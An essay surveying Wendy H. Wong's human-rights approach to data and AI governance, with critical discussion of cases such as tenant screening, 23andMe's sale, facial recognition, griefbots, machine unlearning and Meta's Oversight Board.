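# Wendy H. Wong on data, human rights and AI governance

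## Who Wong is and what she argues

Wendy H. Wong is a political scientist at the University of British Columbia's Okanagan campus who works on human rights and digital technology. She argues that the values behind human rights should govern data about people, because those data record how people live and could not exist without people. She extends this argument to artificial intelligence (AI), which depends on such data. According to the Munk School at the University of Toronto's summary of her 2025 Woods Lecture, she said that regulation must focus on how pervasive data have become in human life to be useful.

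Wong came to the subject by studying activists. Her 2008 doctoral dissertation examined how Amnesty International shaped human rights politics, and she later wrote two books on non-governmental organisations (NGOs). That research relied on interviews, and university ethics rules required her to plan in advance how each person would consent and how anyone could later withdraw. In *Does privacy exist anymore?*, a podcast interview with The Creative Process, she said that AI makers do not give the same weight to the humanity in their data.

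Wong taught at the University of Toronto from 2008. From 2020 to 2022 she was one of the first research leads at its Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, which supported early work on her book about data. She now holds a Principal's Research Chair in Datafication at UBC. She and the computer scientist Pourang Irani lead the Digital Transparency cluster, a research group that aims to help the public understand the safety of these technologies, according to UBC Okanagan News' *Championing human rights in a world of artificial intelligence* (2024).

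Wong (2023), in *We, the Data*, spends two chapters on her concepts and then applies them to claims to own data, facial recognition, chatbots built from data about the dead, and the board Facebook set up to review its content decisions. A chapter on data literacy, which she claims is a human right, comes before the conclusion. The book won Canada's Balsillie Prize for Public Policy in 2024, from a field of 58 titles, according to the Writers' Trust. In UBC Okanagan News' *UBCO professor's book wins Balsillie Prize for Public Policy* (2024), Wong said she wrote it because social scientists, especially political scientists, had stayed fairly quiet while AI changed how people treat one another.

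### Datafication and the video doorbell

Wong writes about datafication, the recording, analysis and archiving of everyday human activity as digital data. She uses "data source" for the person whose activity produces the data and "data collector" for the company, government or other body that records, stores and analyses it. With many devices the source is also the customer. Someone who buys a watch that counts heartbeats, for example, has at least chosen the device. Wong opens the book with the Ring video doorbell, which films whoever comes near a front door and lets the owner watch by phone. The people it films are often not the ones who bought it. Amazon bought Ring, the company that makes the doorbell, in 2018.

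She imagines a family, the Madeups, who install the doorbell at their home on a busy city street. At first they like it because the parents can see when their teenage twins get home. After a run of parcel thefts, they widen the camera's range to cover more of the pavement and share footage on Ring's Neighbors app. Then the mother, Claire, counts fifty video doorbells on the ten-minute walk to the grocery store. Each household chose its camera for a reason its neighbours would probably accept, but together the cameras record everyone who walks past. Many of those people never chose to be recorded, including children and people who have no other way to reach the bus or train they take to work.

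Ring owners have less control over their footage than they may think. When Wong wrote, Ring had partnerships with at least 1,800 US law enforcement agencies. If an owner refused to share footage, police with a warrant could get it from the company.

Claire's husband, Jason, thinks the worry is overblown because the family is doing nothing wrong and the camera helps keep the twins safe. Wong sides with Claire and concludes that such technologies, which sometimes feel wrong, really are wrong. The story does not justify that conclusion. Nobody who walks past the cameras suffers more than unease, so a reader who agrees with Jason will find no injury to weigh against the stolen parcels. The story shows much more convincingly how individual choices can create a collective problem. Fifty defensible purchases have produced a record of the street that nobody decided to make, and when Claire decides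 to switch off her camera, her son Jack points out that everyone else would have to do the same.

### Four values from the Universal Declaration

To explain what is wrong with such a record, Wong goes back to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly approved in 1948 as a common standard for all nations. It is not a treaty and created no binding legal duties. One of its drafters, the French lawyer René Cassin, compared its structure to the portico of a temple. Glendon (2004) describes the parts in *The Rule of Law in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*. The preamble forms the steps, and dignity, liberty, equality and brotherhood, from the first two articles, are the foundation blocks. Four columns of rights stand on these blocks: rights of the individual, rights of people in relation to one another and to groups, spiritual and political rights,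 and economic, social and cultural rights. Three closing articles on limits, duties and the social order form the pediment across the top. According to First Things' *Reflections on the UDHR*, Cassin also insisted that the text open with a statement about what all human beings have in common, before any particular right.

Wong adopts the four foundation blocks but renames liberty as autonomy and brotherhood as community. She warns that none of them can be reduced to a simple definition, but she gives each a working one. Autonomy means making choices freely and acting on them. Dignity concerns a person's worth, both as the person feels it and as others respect it. Equality combines freedom from discrimination with a baseline of treatment, and community covers social ties and membership.

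Datafication affects all four. Wong told UBC Okanagan News that companies profiling people can steer them towards particular outcomes, which reduces their autonomy. In a summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, she adds that permanent, widely copied data put dignity at risk because nobody knows how others will use the data later. She treats the imbalance between the people data come from and those who collect them as an equality issue. Community also changes, because people now know different things about one another.

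Wong chose not to assess how datafication affects each recognised right separately. In a Schwartz Reisman Institute interview about her book *We, the Data* (2023), she explained that the effect on any one right may change as AI advances, and she wanted tools that would last longer. Another reason, she argues in the book, is that people have until now understood the values behind human rights mainly through the body, as a matter of who may move, speak or learn without interference. Data can shape a person's life without physical contact. She thinks policymakers who address one right at a time, usually privacy or free expression, will miss that change.

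Cassin's image supports this move only in part. In the portico, the blocks hold up the columns, and Glendon stresses that Cassin's general principles guide the interpretation of the specific rights. On this reading, a value such as dignity helps a court interpret the right to privacy, which stands in the second column, but does not by itself establish what a data collector may not do. Wong accepts some of this, since she presents the values as inspiration for applying the existing rights. The harder problem is that the values can conflict. The Neighbors app strengthens community by making the Madeups feel more neighbourly, but it reduces pedestrians' autonomy. The Declaration deals with such conflicts in its articles on limits and duties, which form Cassin's pediment, but Wong's four values have no equivalent.

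### What makes data sticky

Wong thinks that older ideas of human rights fit data badly because data are "sticky", like gum on a shoe. *On data's 'practical immortality'*, Poon's (2024) review of her book, quotes her four-part definition of stickiness: co-createdness, mundanity, linkedness and practical immortality.

Data are mundane because they record things that people can hardly avoid doing, such as walking, taking transit or using a search engine. They are linked because collectors pool, sell and recombine them. Wong cites researchers who, as early as 2016, could identify a person, and their age, gender and ethnicity, from the location data of as few as two apps. Data are immortal in practice because, even if a collector deletes a file, the person it describes cannot find out who else holds a copy and has to assume that somebody does. They are co-created because each item needs both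 a person who acts and a collector who decides to record the act, so the data have no clear owner.

Wong uses "stickiness" for four features of data, which obscures how different their remedies would be. Mundanity explains why so many data come into existence. Linkage and practical immortality concern what happens to them afterwards, and co-creation concerns who may claim them. Wong illustrates stickiness with two women who ran into tenant-screening reports, the background checks that landlords buy on applicants, and their cases would likewise need different remedies.

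Samantha Johnson was looking for an apartment in Oregon in 2018 when automated reports wrongly attributed offences to her, including burglary in Minnesota and selling methamphetamine in Kentucky. The software had merged her with five other women, one of whom was in jail at the time. Johnson persuaded a landlord to listen and got a home. Wong argues that stickiness burdens people unequally, since other applicants never get a hearing. Karpinski (2025) supports her in *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs*, reporting that landlords still rely on wrong or outdated reports and use them disproportionately to turn away Black and Latino renters. Johnson's trouble, though, came from a false match, which the companies would have prevented by checking their matches properly.

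Accurate data would not have helped Rafaela Aldaco, though Wong gets an important detail of her case wrong. In Wong's account, Aldaco, a single mother of two, had won a place in a housing programme and came to collect her key. Staff told her that a report from the screening company RentGrow showed a battery conviction from when she was eighteen. She lost the apartment and later her lawsuit. Wong concludes that the courts had expunged the record while other databases kept it.

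The federal appeal court's ruling fits most of this account but contradicts the lesson. According to the opinion in *Aldaco v. RentGrow* (Easterbrook, 2019), Aldaco pleaded guilty in 1996 and completed six months of supervision, after which the state court dismissed the charge. She could then have asked the court to expunge the record, but she never did. The Markup's *When Zombie Data Costs You a Home* (2020) correctly reports a dismissal rather than an expungement.

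The difference matters because the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on background checks, bars screening companies from reporting most adverse information after seven years but lets them report criminal convictions indefinitely. Aldaco argued that Illinois law did not treat her supervision as a conviction. The court held that federal law defines the term and that a guilty plea is enough. RentGrow had also wrongly reported the supervision as sixty months instead of six, but Aldaco had not disputed that figure, and the landlord refused anyone with a battery record, whatever the sentence. An expungement might have given her a better case. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Diversion pleas qualify as convictions under federal background check law* points to a growing number of decisions that interpret the Act as forbidding reports of expunged convictions.

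Aldaco's record therefore lasted more for legal reasons than technical ones. Congress had set no time limit on reporting convictions, and no court had ordered the record erased, so her case does not show data persisting despite a court order. It still bears on dignity as Wong understands it, because Aldaco was denied a home over an offence she had committed almost twenty years earlier, at eighteen.

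The Markup collected several better examples. Helen Stokes alleged that two senior living centres rejected her over arrests whose records had been legally erased. The screening company, RealPage, paid more than $1 million in 2018 to settle the class action she led. Brian Miller's lawsuit describes how the copying can happen. He had got three felony convictions expunged, but the screening firm had allegedly taken its data from the Arizona prison system rather than the courts. Its report listed all three convictions, plus 26 more "felonies" that Miller says were breaches of prison discipline.

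The same reporters described a remedy. Since 2010 Pennsylvania's court administration has sold its records to data brokers on condition that they apply its weekly updates, including expungements. Officials audit the brokers and cut off those that fail to comply, and a legal aid attorney in Philadelphia told The Markup that few errors of this kind now turn up there. Stickiness therefore depends partly on how institutions behave, as Wong acknowledges when she writes that regulation can reduce it. But Pennsylvania has leverage because its records are centralised and the brokers need a steady supply of them. A pedestrian filmed by fifty doorbell cameras has no such leverage, because a collector would not miss one person's data.

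### From data subject to data stakeholder

Lawmakers and technology companies commonly use the term "data subject" for a person whom data are about. Wong objects to it because, to a political scientist, a subject, unlike a citizen, has little or no part in making the rules, and because she thinks the term presents data collection as something that simply happens to people. She considers "data citizen" but rejects it because citizenship is a relation to a state, and in her view states have ceded the lead on datafication to Big Tech. By "Big Tech" she means corporations that generate and analyse massive amounts of data with machine learning. Few people can afford to become shareholders in these companies, but she argues that everyone can be a "data stakeholder", a person with a recognised interest, and a say, in how collectors gather and use data about people.

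She gives people this status because data about them could not exist without them, and because they hold human rights, which entitle them to make demands. Her argument has to rely more on rights. Wong stresses that collectors value data mainly for what they reveal about groups. A company can judge someone by patterns it found in other people's records, and that person has a good deal at stake despite having contributed nothing to those records.

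Having a stake in data does not by itself give people a say in how it is used. Someone who gives up a phone or a search engine loses a great deal, while the collector hardly notices the missing data. People might all gain by acting together, but organising takes time and effort that no single person has much reason to put in. Political scientists call this a collective action problem. Wong notes that people usually overcome it in groups small enough for each member to feel invested, but datafication affects nearly everyone. Collectors also make organising harder, she told the Schwartz Reisman Institute, by using algorithms to sort people into groups that they did not choose and generally do not know about. People whom a lender's software has classed as likely to miss a payment, for example, lack the shared workplace that helps factory workers find each other and form a union.

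Her answer comes from her research on NGOs. Activists can take on the work of organising and press the same demand in country after country until it becomes a norm, a shared sense of what is acceptable even where no law compels it. She credits such campaigns with the global rules on torture, land mines and cluster munitions, and she offers the four values as a focal point for a similar effort over data. The precedents fit imperfectly, because opponents of land mines could ask states to ban a specific weapon, while Wong does not want to ban data about people. She accepts that societies depend on knowing things about their members and asks for a balance between sources and collectors, which is harder to demand in the same words everywhere. The four values are broad enough to draw support across many countries, but a company could endorse all of them without changing what it collects.

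## Whether privacy, ownership and deletion are enough

Reformers who want something more specific than the four values can choose from three existing demands: that people decide who collects data about them, that they own the data and can charge for it, or that they can require collectors to erase it. In the third chapter of her book, Wong argues that all three promise individuals a control over data that nobody can have alone.

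### The case for individual control

The legal scholar Alan Westin gave privacy its best-known modern definition in 1967, as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and how far others learn about them. Asking for consent is one way to put that claim into practice. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, a company that relies on consent must ask for it specifically, explain what it covers and make it as easy to withdraw as to give. Consent is attractive because it lets people with different preferences make different choices. One person can share her heart rate with researchers while her neighbour refuses, and neither has to prove that sharing it would cause harm.

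The first argument for data ownership is economic. In *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* (2018), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl argue that data are the product of people's work and that technology companies should pay for them. They propose that organisations similar to unions bargain over data on their members' behalf, so that no one has to negotiate with Google alone. A simpler proposal is the "data dividend", which Reason, a libertarian magazine, compares to Alaska's payments of oil money to its residents. Resentment also plays a part. Streamr's *Privacy is dead, long live data ownership* describes how its writer quit Facebook in 2012, just as the company was going public at a value of $100 billion, to stop being an "infoslave".

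People's lives change after they consent to the use of their data, and deletion handles this better than consent does. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices that Mario Costeja González's property would be auctioned to recover social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still returned the notices. In its 2014 *Google Spain* ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a search engine must stop listing such pages under a person's name on request if the information is inadequate, no longer relevant or excessive, unless the public has a stronger interest in finding it. The newspaper's own page stayed online. Article 17 of the GDPR later put a wider right to erasure, or "right to be forgotten", into law. A company must erase personal data when, for example, it no longer needs them or the person withdraws the consent it relied on, with exceptions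 for free expression, legal duties and some research. If the company has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who hold copies.

Delisting a page from search results answers Wong's point about the stickiness of data better than it may seem. Costeja needed employers and neighbours to stop coming across the notice so easily, which did not require destroying every copy.

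### What co-creation proves

Wong argues that data are co-created by a source and a collector, so few are truly "yours", as she put it for the Next Big Idea Club. She adds that data about one person also reveal things about others, and concludes that rights people exercise individually will miss harms to groups. In *Kolonisasi Kewargaan Digital*, a review of her book, Al Akbar (2026) argues that the fault these rights share is the language of ownership, which leads people to treat data as a thing that somebody can hold or destroy.

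The first step rules out only the strongest form of ownership. If a customer owned the record of a purchase outright, the shop could not keep its own accounts. But two people who write a song together both own it, and that kind of shared ownership is enough for Lanier and Weyl's case. When two parties make something valuable and one of them keeps all the money, the other has a grievance, so co-creation arguably supports payment for data.

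It weakens the case for privacy and deletion even less, because neither depends on ownership. A doctor writes a patient's medical record and the hospital keeps the file, yet both owe the patient confidentiality. Costeja did not claim to own the auction notice, and the court weighed its effect on him against the public's interest in finding it. Wong seems to grant the point when she says data can lack a clear owner "even if there is a clear harm or effect". If the harm is clear, a person can object to it without first establishing who made the data.

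Co-creation also creates a problem for Wong's own position. If contributing to data earns a claim to them, the collector has a claim too, and someone who secretly films a street contributes a good deal. Wong needs a reason to put the person filmed first, and the fact that data depend equally on both parties does not provide one. Al Akbar makes the related complaint that stickiness describes how data attach to people without explaining why the attachment matters so much. The review's explanation comes from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people experience the world through their bodies. On this view, a record of someone's sleep or movements is a trace of that person's life and only incidentally a company's product. That would give the person recorded a stronger claim than the collector, but it would also give up the even balance that "co-creation" suggests.

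The later steps in Wong's argument are much stronger. Suppose a thousand people freely give an insurer the data from their watches, and the insurer finds that a certain sleep pattern tends to precede heart trouble. It can then charge more to a customer whose sleep shows the pattern, though she had no part in the study and may never get ill. Although the volunteers validly consented to share their own data, they could not have consented for her.

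Privacy scholars had noticed this before Wong. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen based *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) on the observation that the law focuses on the relation between a person and a data collector and neglects the relations among people whom the same data describe. Even then, a review in Jotwell, a journal in which law professors recommend recent scholarship, described the move away from a purely individual idea of privacy as familiar. Wong's criticism therefore applies more to legislation and public debate than to scholarship. Slaw's *The Shared Secret* (2026) criticizes Canadian law for still treating each data subject as a "silo", even for genes.

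Viljoen's argument is also a challenge to Wong, because she criticises reforms based on dignity as well as those based on property. Both concentrate on a person's relation to data about herself. Wong can reply that her four values include community and equality, but she has to show that these contribute to her argument. Al Akbar doubts that the language of human rights is enough to address concerns beyond the individual, since liberal rights were mainly meant to protect individuals. *Data protection beyond data rights*, a study of bodies that would govern data on behalf of groups, takes the more moderate view that collective schemes can complement individual rights and make up for some of their limits.

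Wong also has a tactical objection to privacy. She told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that talk of privacy invites a "So what?" from people who think they have nothing to hide, and that the real concerns are autonomy and dignity. The lawyer Elizabeth Renieris gives a more practical reason to look beyond individual choice. She points out in the Berkman Klein Center's *Moral Data Markets* (2020) that people don't have to check that a building is structurally sound before they walk in. Building rules protect visitors who never signed anything, and it is hard to see how consent, payment or deletion could do that.

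### The sale of 23andMe

All of these issues arise in genetic testing. 23andMe sold kits that let people learn about their ancestry and health risks from a saliva sample. According to Cohen (2025), in *23andMe's bankruptcy raises concerns about privacy*, the company filed for bankruptcy on 23 March 2025 to sell itself quickly, and its main attraction to buyers was genetic data from more than 15 million customers.

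Nine days later, Wong's Globe and Mail article *The ills of Signal and 23andMe offer chilling lessons* discussed the company alongside that month's scandal in Washington. Michael Waltz, the US national security adviser, had accidentally added a journalist to a group chat about bombing Houthi rebels in Yemen. The messages were set to delete themselves, but screenshots made them permanent. Wong's lesson is that digital life has unintended and often unpredictable consequences. The screenshots illustrate her point about deletion well. The sale of 23andMe is a poorer example of unpredictability, because the company's privacy statement, which DW quotes, had told customers that it could sell or transfer their personal information in a bankruptcy.

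On paper, then, consent covered the sale. Calgary Journal's *Bankrupt 23andMe wants to sell Canadians' genetic information* (2026) reports that 23andMe had promised not to share genetic information with third parties unless customers agreed. Kawaguchi and Lee's *DNA For Sale* (2025) reports that about 80% of customers agreed to research on data stripped of their names. It is doubtful that many were thinking of a bankruptcy auction when they agreed. In June 2025, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that the company needed each customer's express consent to the transfer.

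The buyer was TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, which paid $305 million and outbid the drug maker Regeneron. It agreed to keep the existing privacy policies, let customers delete their data or leave research at any time, set up a privacy advisory board and limit any later sale. *Every Product You Use Is Another Company You Trust*, an essay on consumer technology, calls this a happier ending than many people expected. The sale included the data of customers who did nothing.

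Ownership would have added little. The sale price comes to about $20 per customer, and it covered the business as well as the database. Ownership would also have let each customer sell something that belongs partly to other people. Ramanan, Vinod and colleagues explain in *Principles and Policy Recommendations for Comprehensive Genetic Data Governance* that each parent passes on a random half of their genome, so any decision about one person's genes also affects their relatives.

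Deletion gave 23andMe customers more protection. By June, 1.9 million of them had asked the company to erase their data. It kept some genetic information, along with dates of birth and sex, to comply with laboratory regulations, and it could not remove data from finished research. Even so, customers who deleted their accounts had much less to fear from the next owner.

A customer's DNA also reveals information about relatives who have no account to delete. If a man carries a harmful mutation in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer, his sister may well carry it too, and Slaw puts his daughter's chance at 50%. Even distant relatives can make a person identifiable. Ramanan and colleagues recount how police identified the Golden State Killer in 2018 by uploading crime-scene DNA to a public genealogy site, where the closest relatives they could identify shared only a great-great-great-great-grandfather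 with him. According to Jackson's *Your DNA Kit Feeds a Surveillance Database* (2026), researchers found in the same year that a database covering 2% of a population contains a third-cousin match for almost anyone in it.

The 2023 breach at 23andMe shows that people who agree to share their data can be exposed by other people's passwords. It is often cited as proof of the broader point above, but these customers had at least signed up. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that the intruder got into just over 18,000 accounts and reached data on almost 7 million customers, or nearly 400 for each account. The intruder did this through DNA Relatives, a feature customers had chosen to use to share information with their genetic matches. *The 23andMe data breach reveals the vulnerabilities of our interconnected data*, published in The Conversation, says that some account holders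 had allegedly reused passwords from other sites.

Restricting what anyone may do with genetic information is more promising than giving relatives a veto. A veto would let a brother forbid his sister to learn her own risk of cancer, which is a worse harm than the one it would address. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act already bars employers and health insurers from using genetic information against people, including information about their relatives, but it does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Ramanan and colleagues want Congress to extend it. Such a rule protects the sister whether or not anyone asked her brother for consent, and Wong's collective argument is useful here.

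Wong's four values help to describe the case. Only the customer could leave, so the relative had less autonomy. On dignity, Arnold and Bonython object in *The Indignity of Abstraction* that genetic testing services depend on reducing people to sets of data, and a bankruptcy auction makes that reduction plain. The breach also raised a question of equality, because the hacker mainly sought out customers of Chinese and Ashkenazi Jewish descent. DNA Relatives served community by connecting families, but it also spread the breach. However, the values give the judge no clear reason to prefer TTAM to Regeneron, or to block both, and the protections that customers did receive came from ordinary privacy terms.

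### Faces

Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into a string of numbers and compares that string with others. Wong finds it "kind of strange" to call a face private, since people show their faces to everyone they meet. Her objections to the technology are instead that faces are central to how people understand their dignity, as she argues in her fourth chapter, and that the software has worked worse for some races and genders.

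Recent measurements support the second charge. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software police use to search their national database of photographs, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. The laboratory measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database still produced a match, an error that can lead police to an innocent person. At one setting, these false matches occurred in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black people was more than a hundred times the rate for white people, and the rate for Black women was higher still, at 9.9%.

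Better software can close such a gap. The Home Office said that it had already bought a replacement in which independent testers found no statistically significant bias. If that holds up in use, the complaint about unequal errors no longer applies, but the complaint about surveillance gets stronger, because software that never errs can identify everyone at a demonstration and people cannot leave their faces behind. Equality also remains a concern, because police can point accurate cameras at some neighbourhoods and not at others. Wong's appeal to dignity is less persuasive, at least as a general objection to turning faces into data, because millions of people unlock their phones this way without feeling degraded. They would feel differently about a stranger scanning their faces in the street, so how the data are used seems to matter more than whether they exist.

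Consent has also worked better here than Wong's remark about private faces suggests. The string of numbers that a company computes from a public face can still be private. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before they collect such data. The law gave this right to individuals, but it took a class action to make ignoring it expensive. Facebook paid $650 million to settle the case, and in November 2021 it announced that it would delete the facial templates of more than a billion people.

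### Chatbots of the dead

Wong's fifth chapter discusses the dead, who can no longer consent to anything. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *From mourning to machine* describes one common method in which a user gives an AI system a summary of a dead person and a collection of their text messages, and the system then imitates them. In *Chatting with the dead*, Henrickson (2023) discusses a man who trained a chatbot on his late fiancée's messages and had emotional conversations with it. The chatbot appeared to reproduce her style accurately, though she had never agreed to it.

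The journalist James Vlahos had permission for the "Dadbot" he began in 2016, while his father was dying. He collected 91,970 words and designed conversations about his father's childhood, marriage, career and even favourite insults, Poon reports. Such permission is the obvious standard, but it has limits. Vlahos's father agreed to a program that his son would script from his own words. A current language model produces new sentences, so a person who consents to one is agreeing to be given words they never said. *AI ghosts are coming* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025) describes a 2025 case in which the family of a man shot dead in a road rage incident showed a courtroom an AI avatar of him that forgave his killer. His sister had written the speech, so the avatar used his voice to express her forgiveness, however well she may have judged his character.

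Wong wrote that people have no way to opt out of such uses after death. This is mostly right, since the GDPR does not protect the dead, but it lets member states do so, and since 2016 France has let people leave instructions about their data. A workable rule might treat silence as refusal, as some countries do for organ donation. Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), would also require the agreement of those who will talk to the bot. A dying parent may want to leave a bot to children who would find it unbearable.

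Wong's idea of co-creation is most useful in this case. The fiancée wrote her messages to her partner, who had every right to keep and reread them. Copyright law has long divided rights in letters in a similar way. The recipient owns the paper, but the writer keeps the right to publish the words, and that right passes to the writer's heirs. By the same reasoning, her partner may keep the messages but needs permission to build something from them that speaks as her.

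### Removing a person from a trained model

Deletion is also harder once a company has used data to train a model. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights a little at a time, so the model has no entry for a particular person that an engineer could remove. The company can delete the data and retrain from the beginning, but this is very expensive for a large model. Researchers have therefore developed "machine unlearning", which alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. In *Forget Me Not*, the legal scholar Jevan Hutson and two co-authors ask whether unlearning could make the right to deletion meaningful for AI.

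In the 2025 paper *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues showed that compressing a language model can restore much of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. They applied several unlearning methods and then rounded the models' weights, a routine way to run models with fewer computing resources. With methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before compression and 83% after compression to four bits per weight. These methods change the weights only slightly to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so rounding often gives the weights the same values they would have had without unlearning.

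The experiments used news articles and books, and a model may never have memorised an ordinary person's details. Zhang's team also proposed a method that makes larger changes to selected parts of the model and better withstands rounding. Still, the finding supports Wong's claim of practical immortality more directly than her own example of Rafaela Aldaco does, because a developer could try in good faith to delete information, test the result and still release that information to users.

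Regulators can take the cruder step of ordering a company to destroy a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company that had trained facial recognition on its users' pictures, to destroy the resulting models along with the data. This removes the data's influence completely, and it was practical because the models were small and served one company. A regulator would hesitate to scrap a general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users over one person's request, so that person's best chance of keeping their data out of the model is before training starts.

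## Whether human rights can bind technology companies

A right to erase data has little effect unless somebody can make the company comply. Everalbum destroyed its models because a federal agency required it to. Wong thinks states have left much of the power to make and enforce such rules to the companies themselves. According to Carleton University's account of her 2025 lecture, she said Big Tech governs people through access rules and algorithms rather than laws, and challenged policymakers and citizens to "govern the governors". In January 2026 she argued in The Globe and Mail that it was time to hold these companies accountable for governing people's lives.

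### How a company governs

Wong told the Next Big Idea Club that governing means creating order around shared expectations by setting rules and finding ways to enforce them. Political scientists have long accepted that states are not alone in doing this. In 2010 Deborah Avant, Martha Finnemore and Susan Sell used the term "global governors" for authorities that exercise power across borders to affect policy, including companies and NGOs. These governors need others to defer to them. An NGO, for example, has to convince a government that its advice is worth taking.

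In *Big Tech*, Wong (2024) argues that technology companies do not need such deference because people already live so much of their lives on the companies' products. Twitter limited every message to 140 characters, and later to 280, without asking any policymaker. Its successor, X, lets paying users write more. Wong borrows the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law" for rules of this kind, which the software prevents users from breaking.

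Apple's rules have had larger effects. Software developers who wanted to reach iPhone owners had to go through Apple's App Store, which took a 30% commission, and they protested these terms for years. Wong treats this as governing. She also notes that regulators in Europe, the United States and elsewhere have begun to curtail the practice, which counts against her claim that states have ceded the lead to Big Tech.

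Canada had mixed success when it tried something similar. In 2023 Google and Facebook threatened to block news there because a new law would make them pay publishers. Wong objected that cutting millions of people off from news affects their freedom of expression and conscience, along with other rights that depend on being informed. Google settled with the government and agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year. Meta, Facebook's parent company, blocked news, which the law could not prevent because it only required platforms to pay for news they carried. Canadians who had relied on Facebook for news had no say in the outcome.

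In the Weatherhead Center's *Who Elected Big Tech?* (2025), the political scientist Allison Stanger describes this power in even stronger terms, calling technology companies "digital sovereigns" that hold something like government power without a government's constitutional obligations. Some states have responded by seeking "digital sovereignty" of their own, meaning control over the data and computing infrastructure their people depend on. Wong and Jamie Duncan called this "a means to an uncertain goal" in the title of a 2025 article in The Globe and Mail. There is good reason for doubt, since moving Canadian residents' data from American servers to Canadian ones would change who controls the data but might give the residents no more say than before.

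### The Oversight Board

Wong's main example of a company that governs is Meta, whose products reach more than three billion people and whose rules determine what they may post. In her sixth chapter, she examines the Oversight Board, which reviews how Meta applies those rules on Facebook and Instagram. The Harvard law professor Noah Feldman came up with the idea, and Mark Zuckerberg announced it in November 2018 after years of outside pressure. According to Klonick's history of its creation, the Board was meant to hear appeals over users' posts and recommend policy changes. It began work in 2020.

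Wong is interested in Meta's Oversight Board because it uses international human rights law to justify its decisions, although Meta has no duties under any human rights treaty. Some legal scholars wondered whether Facebook had created a kind of human rights tribunal. Whether the comparison holds depends on how independent the Board is and what it can make Meta do.

Facebook chose the Oversight Board's first four co-chairs and selected the other original members jointly with them. Two of those four, Michael McConnell and Helle Thorning-Schmidt, were still among the five co-chairs who signed the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). A committee of the Board now picks new members, and trustees formally appoint them. The trustees cannot dismiss members over their content decisions. They also oversee the Board's money, which is held in an irrevocable trust, so Meta cannot take back what it has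 already paid.

Meta can, however, decide whether to pay more. The annual report records a contribution of $30 million to fund the Board through 2027, while Reuters describes the commitment as at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 Meta added $13 million. Co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that this would keep the Board running through 2028 and that Meta had renewed its promise to refer difficult cases and answer recommendations. These arrangements protect individual members well but the institution less, because it needs the company it judges to keep renewing its support.

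The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. By Wong's count, it had decided 34 cases by February 2023, little more than one a month, for platforms with billions of users. Most of its influence must therefore come from the recommendations, which Meta has to answer within 60 days. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says the company had responded to 326 of them by December 2025. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts the share it implemented at about 75%. That is a respectable record for unenforceable advice, though the percentage counts a clearer notice to users the same as a change in the rules.

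In its best-known case, the Board upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, but it objected that the suspension had no time limit. It left Facebook to set one, and the company chose two years. *The Oversight Board's Dormant Power to Review Facebook's Algorithms*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes the Board as passing the buck.

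Meta tested the Board's influence much more severely in January 2025, when Zuckerberg announced that the company would end fact-checking in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Quartz (2026) reports that the Board sharply criticised the changes that April and asked Meta to assess their effects on human rights. Unlike a constitutional court, which can strike down a law that violates rights, the Board could not reverse the changes. It can only apply Meta's rules to particular posts and advise Meta to write better ones. That December, after listing its achievements over five years, the Board acknowledged its frustrations, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*.

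The Board is also an odd main example for a book about data. It decides which posts stay up, while Wong objects that companies record people's lives and use the records to sort and steer them. Users can appeal to the Board over a deleted photograph, but not over what Meta has inferred from their clicks. Akanbi and Hill (2023) pair the Board with a case that fits Wong's argument better. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a neighbourhood full of sensors on Toronto's waterfront. When residents objected to its plans for the data, it proposed an independent trust to govern the data. Akanbi and Hill observe that both companies answered their critics by borrowing legal forms, a court for Meta and a trust for Sidewalk Labs. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in 2020, blaming the economy, so it is unknown whether the trust would have restrained the company.

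Wong expected other companies to follow Meta's example. Members of the Board have since suggested that they could advise companies that make generative AI. According to Quartz, this would require changing the Board's legal documents, and it is unclear whether Meta would allow it.

### What international law asks of companies

Lawyers object that human rights treaties don't bind Meta because it never signed one. The two main treaties, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights, bind the states that join them. A company cannot join, and a person it harms cannot bring a complaint against it to the United Nations committees that monitor the treaties. Wong accepts this, writing that responsibility for human rights falls on states while businesses must "respect" them, and she asks, "But what if they don't?"

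The requirement that businesses respect human rights comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie drafted and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, states must protect people from abuses by companies. Companies have a responsibility to avoid violating rights and to deal with any harm they are involved in, and victims should have access to a remedy, through the courts or a company's own complaints procedure. To meet its responsibility, a company should carry out "human rights due diligence", which means looking for ways its business could harm people, acting on what it finds, checking whether the action worked and reporting the results.

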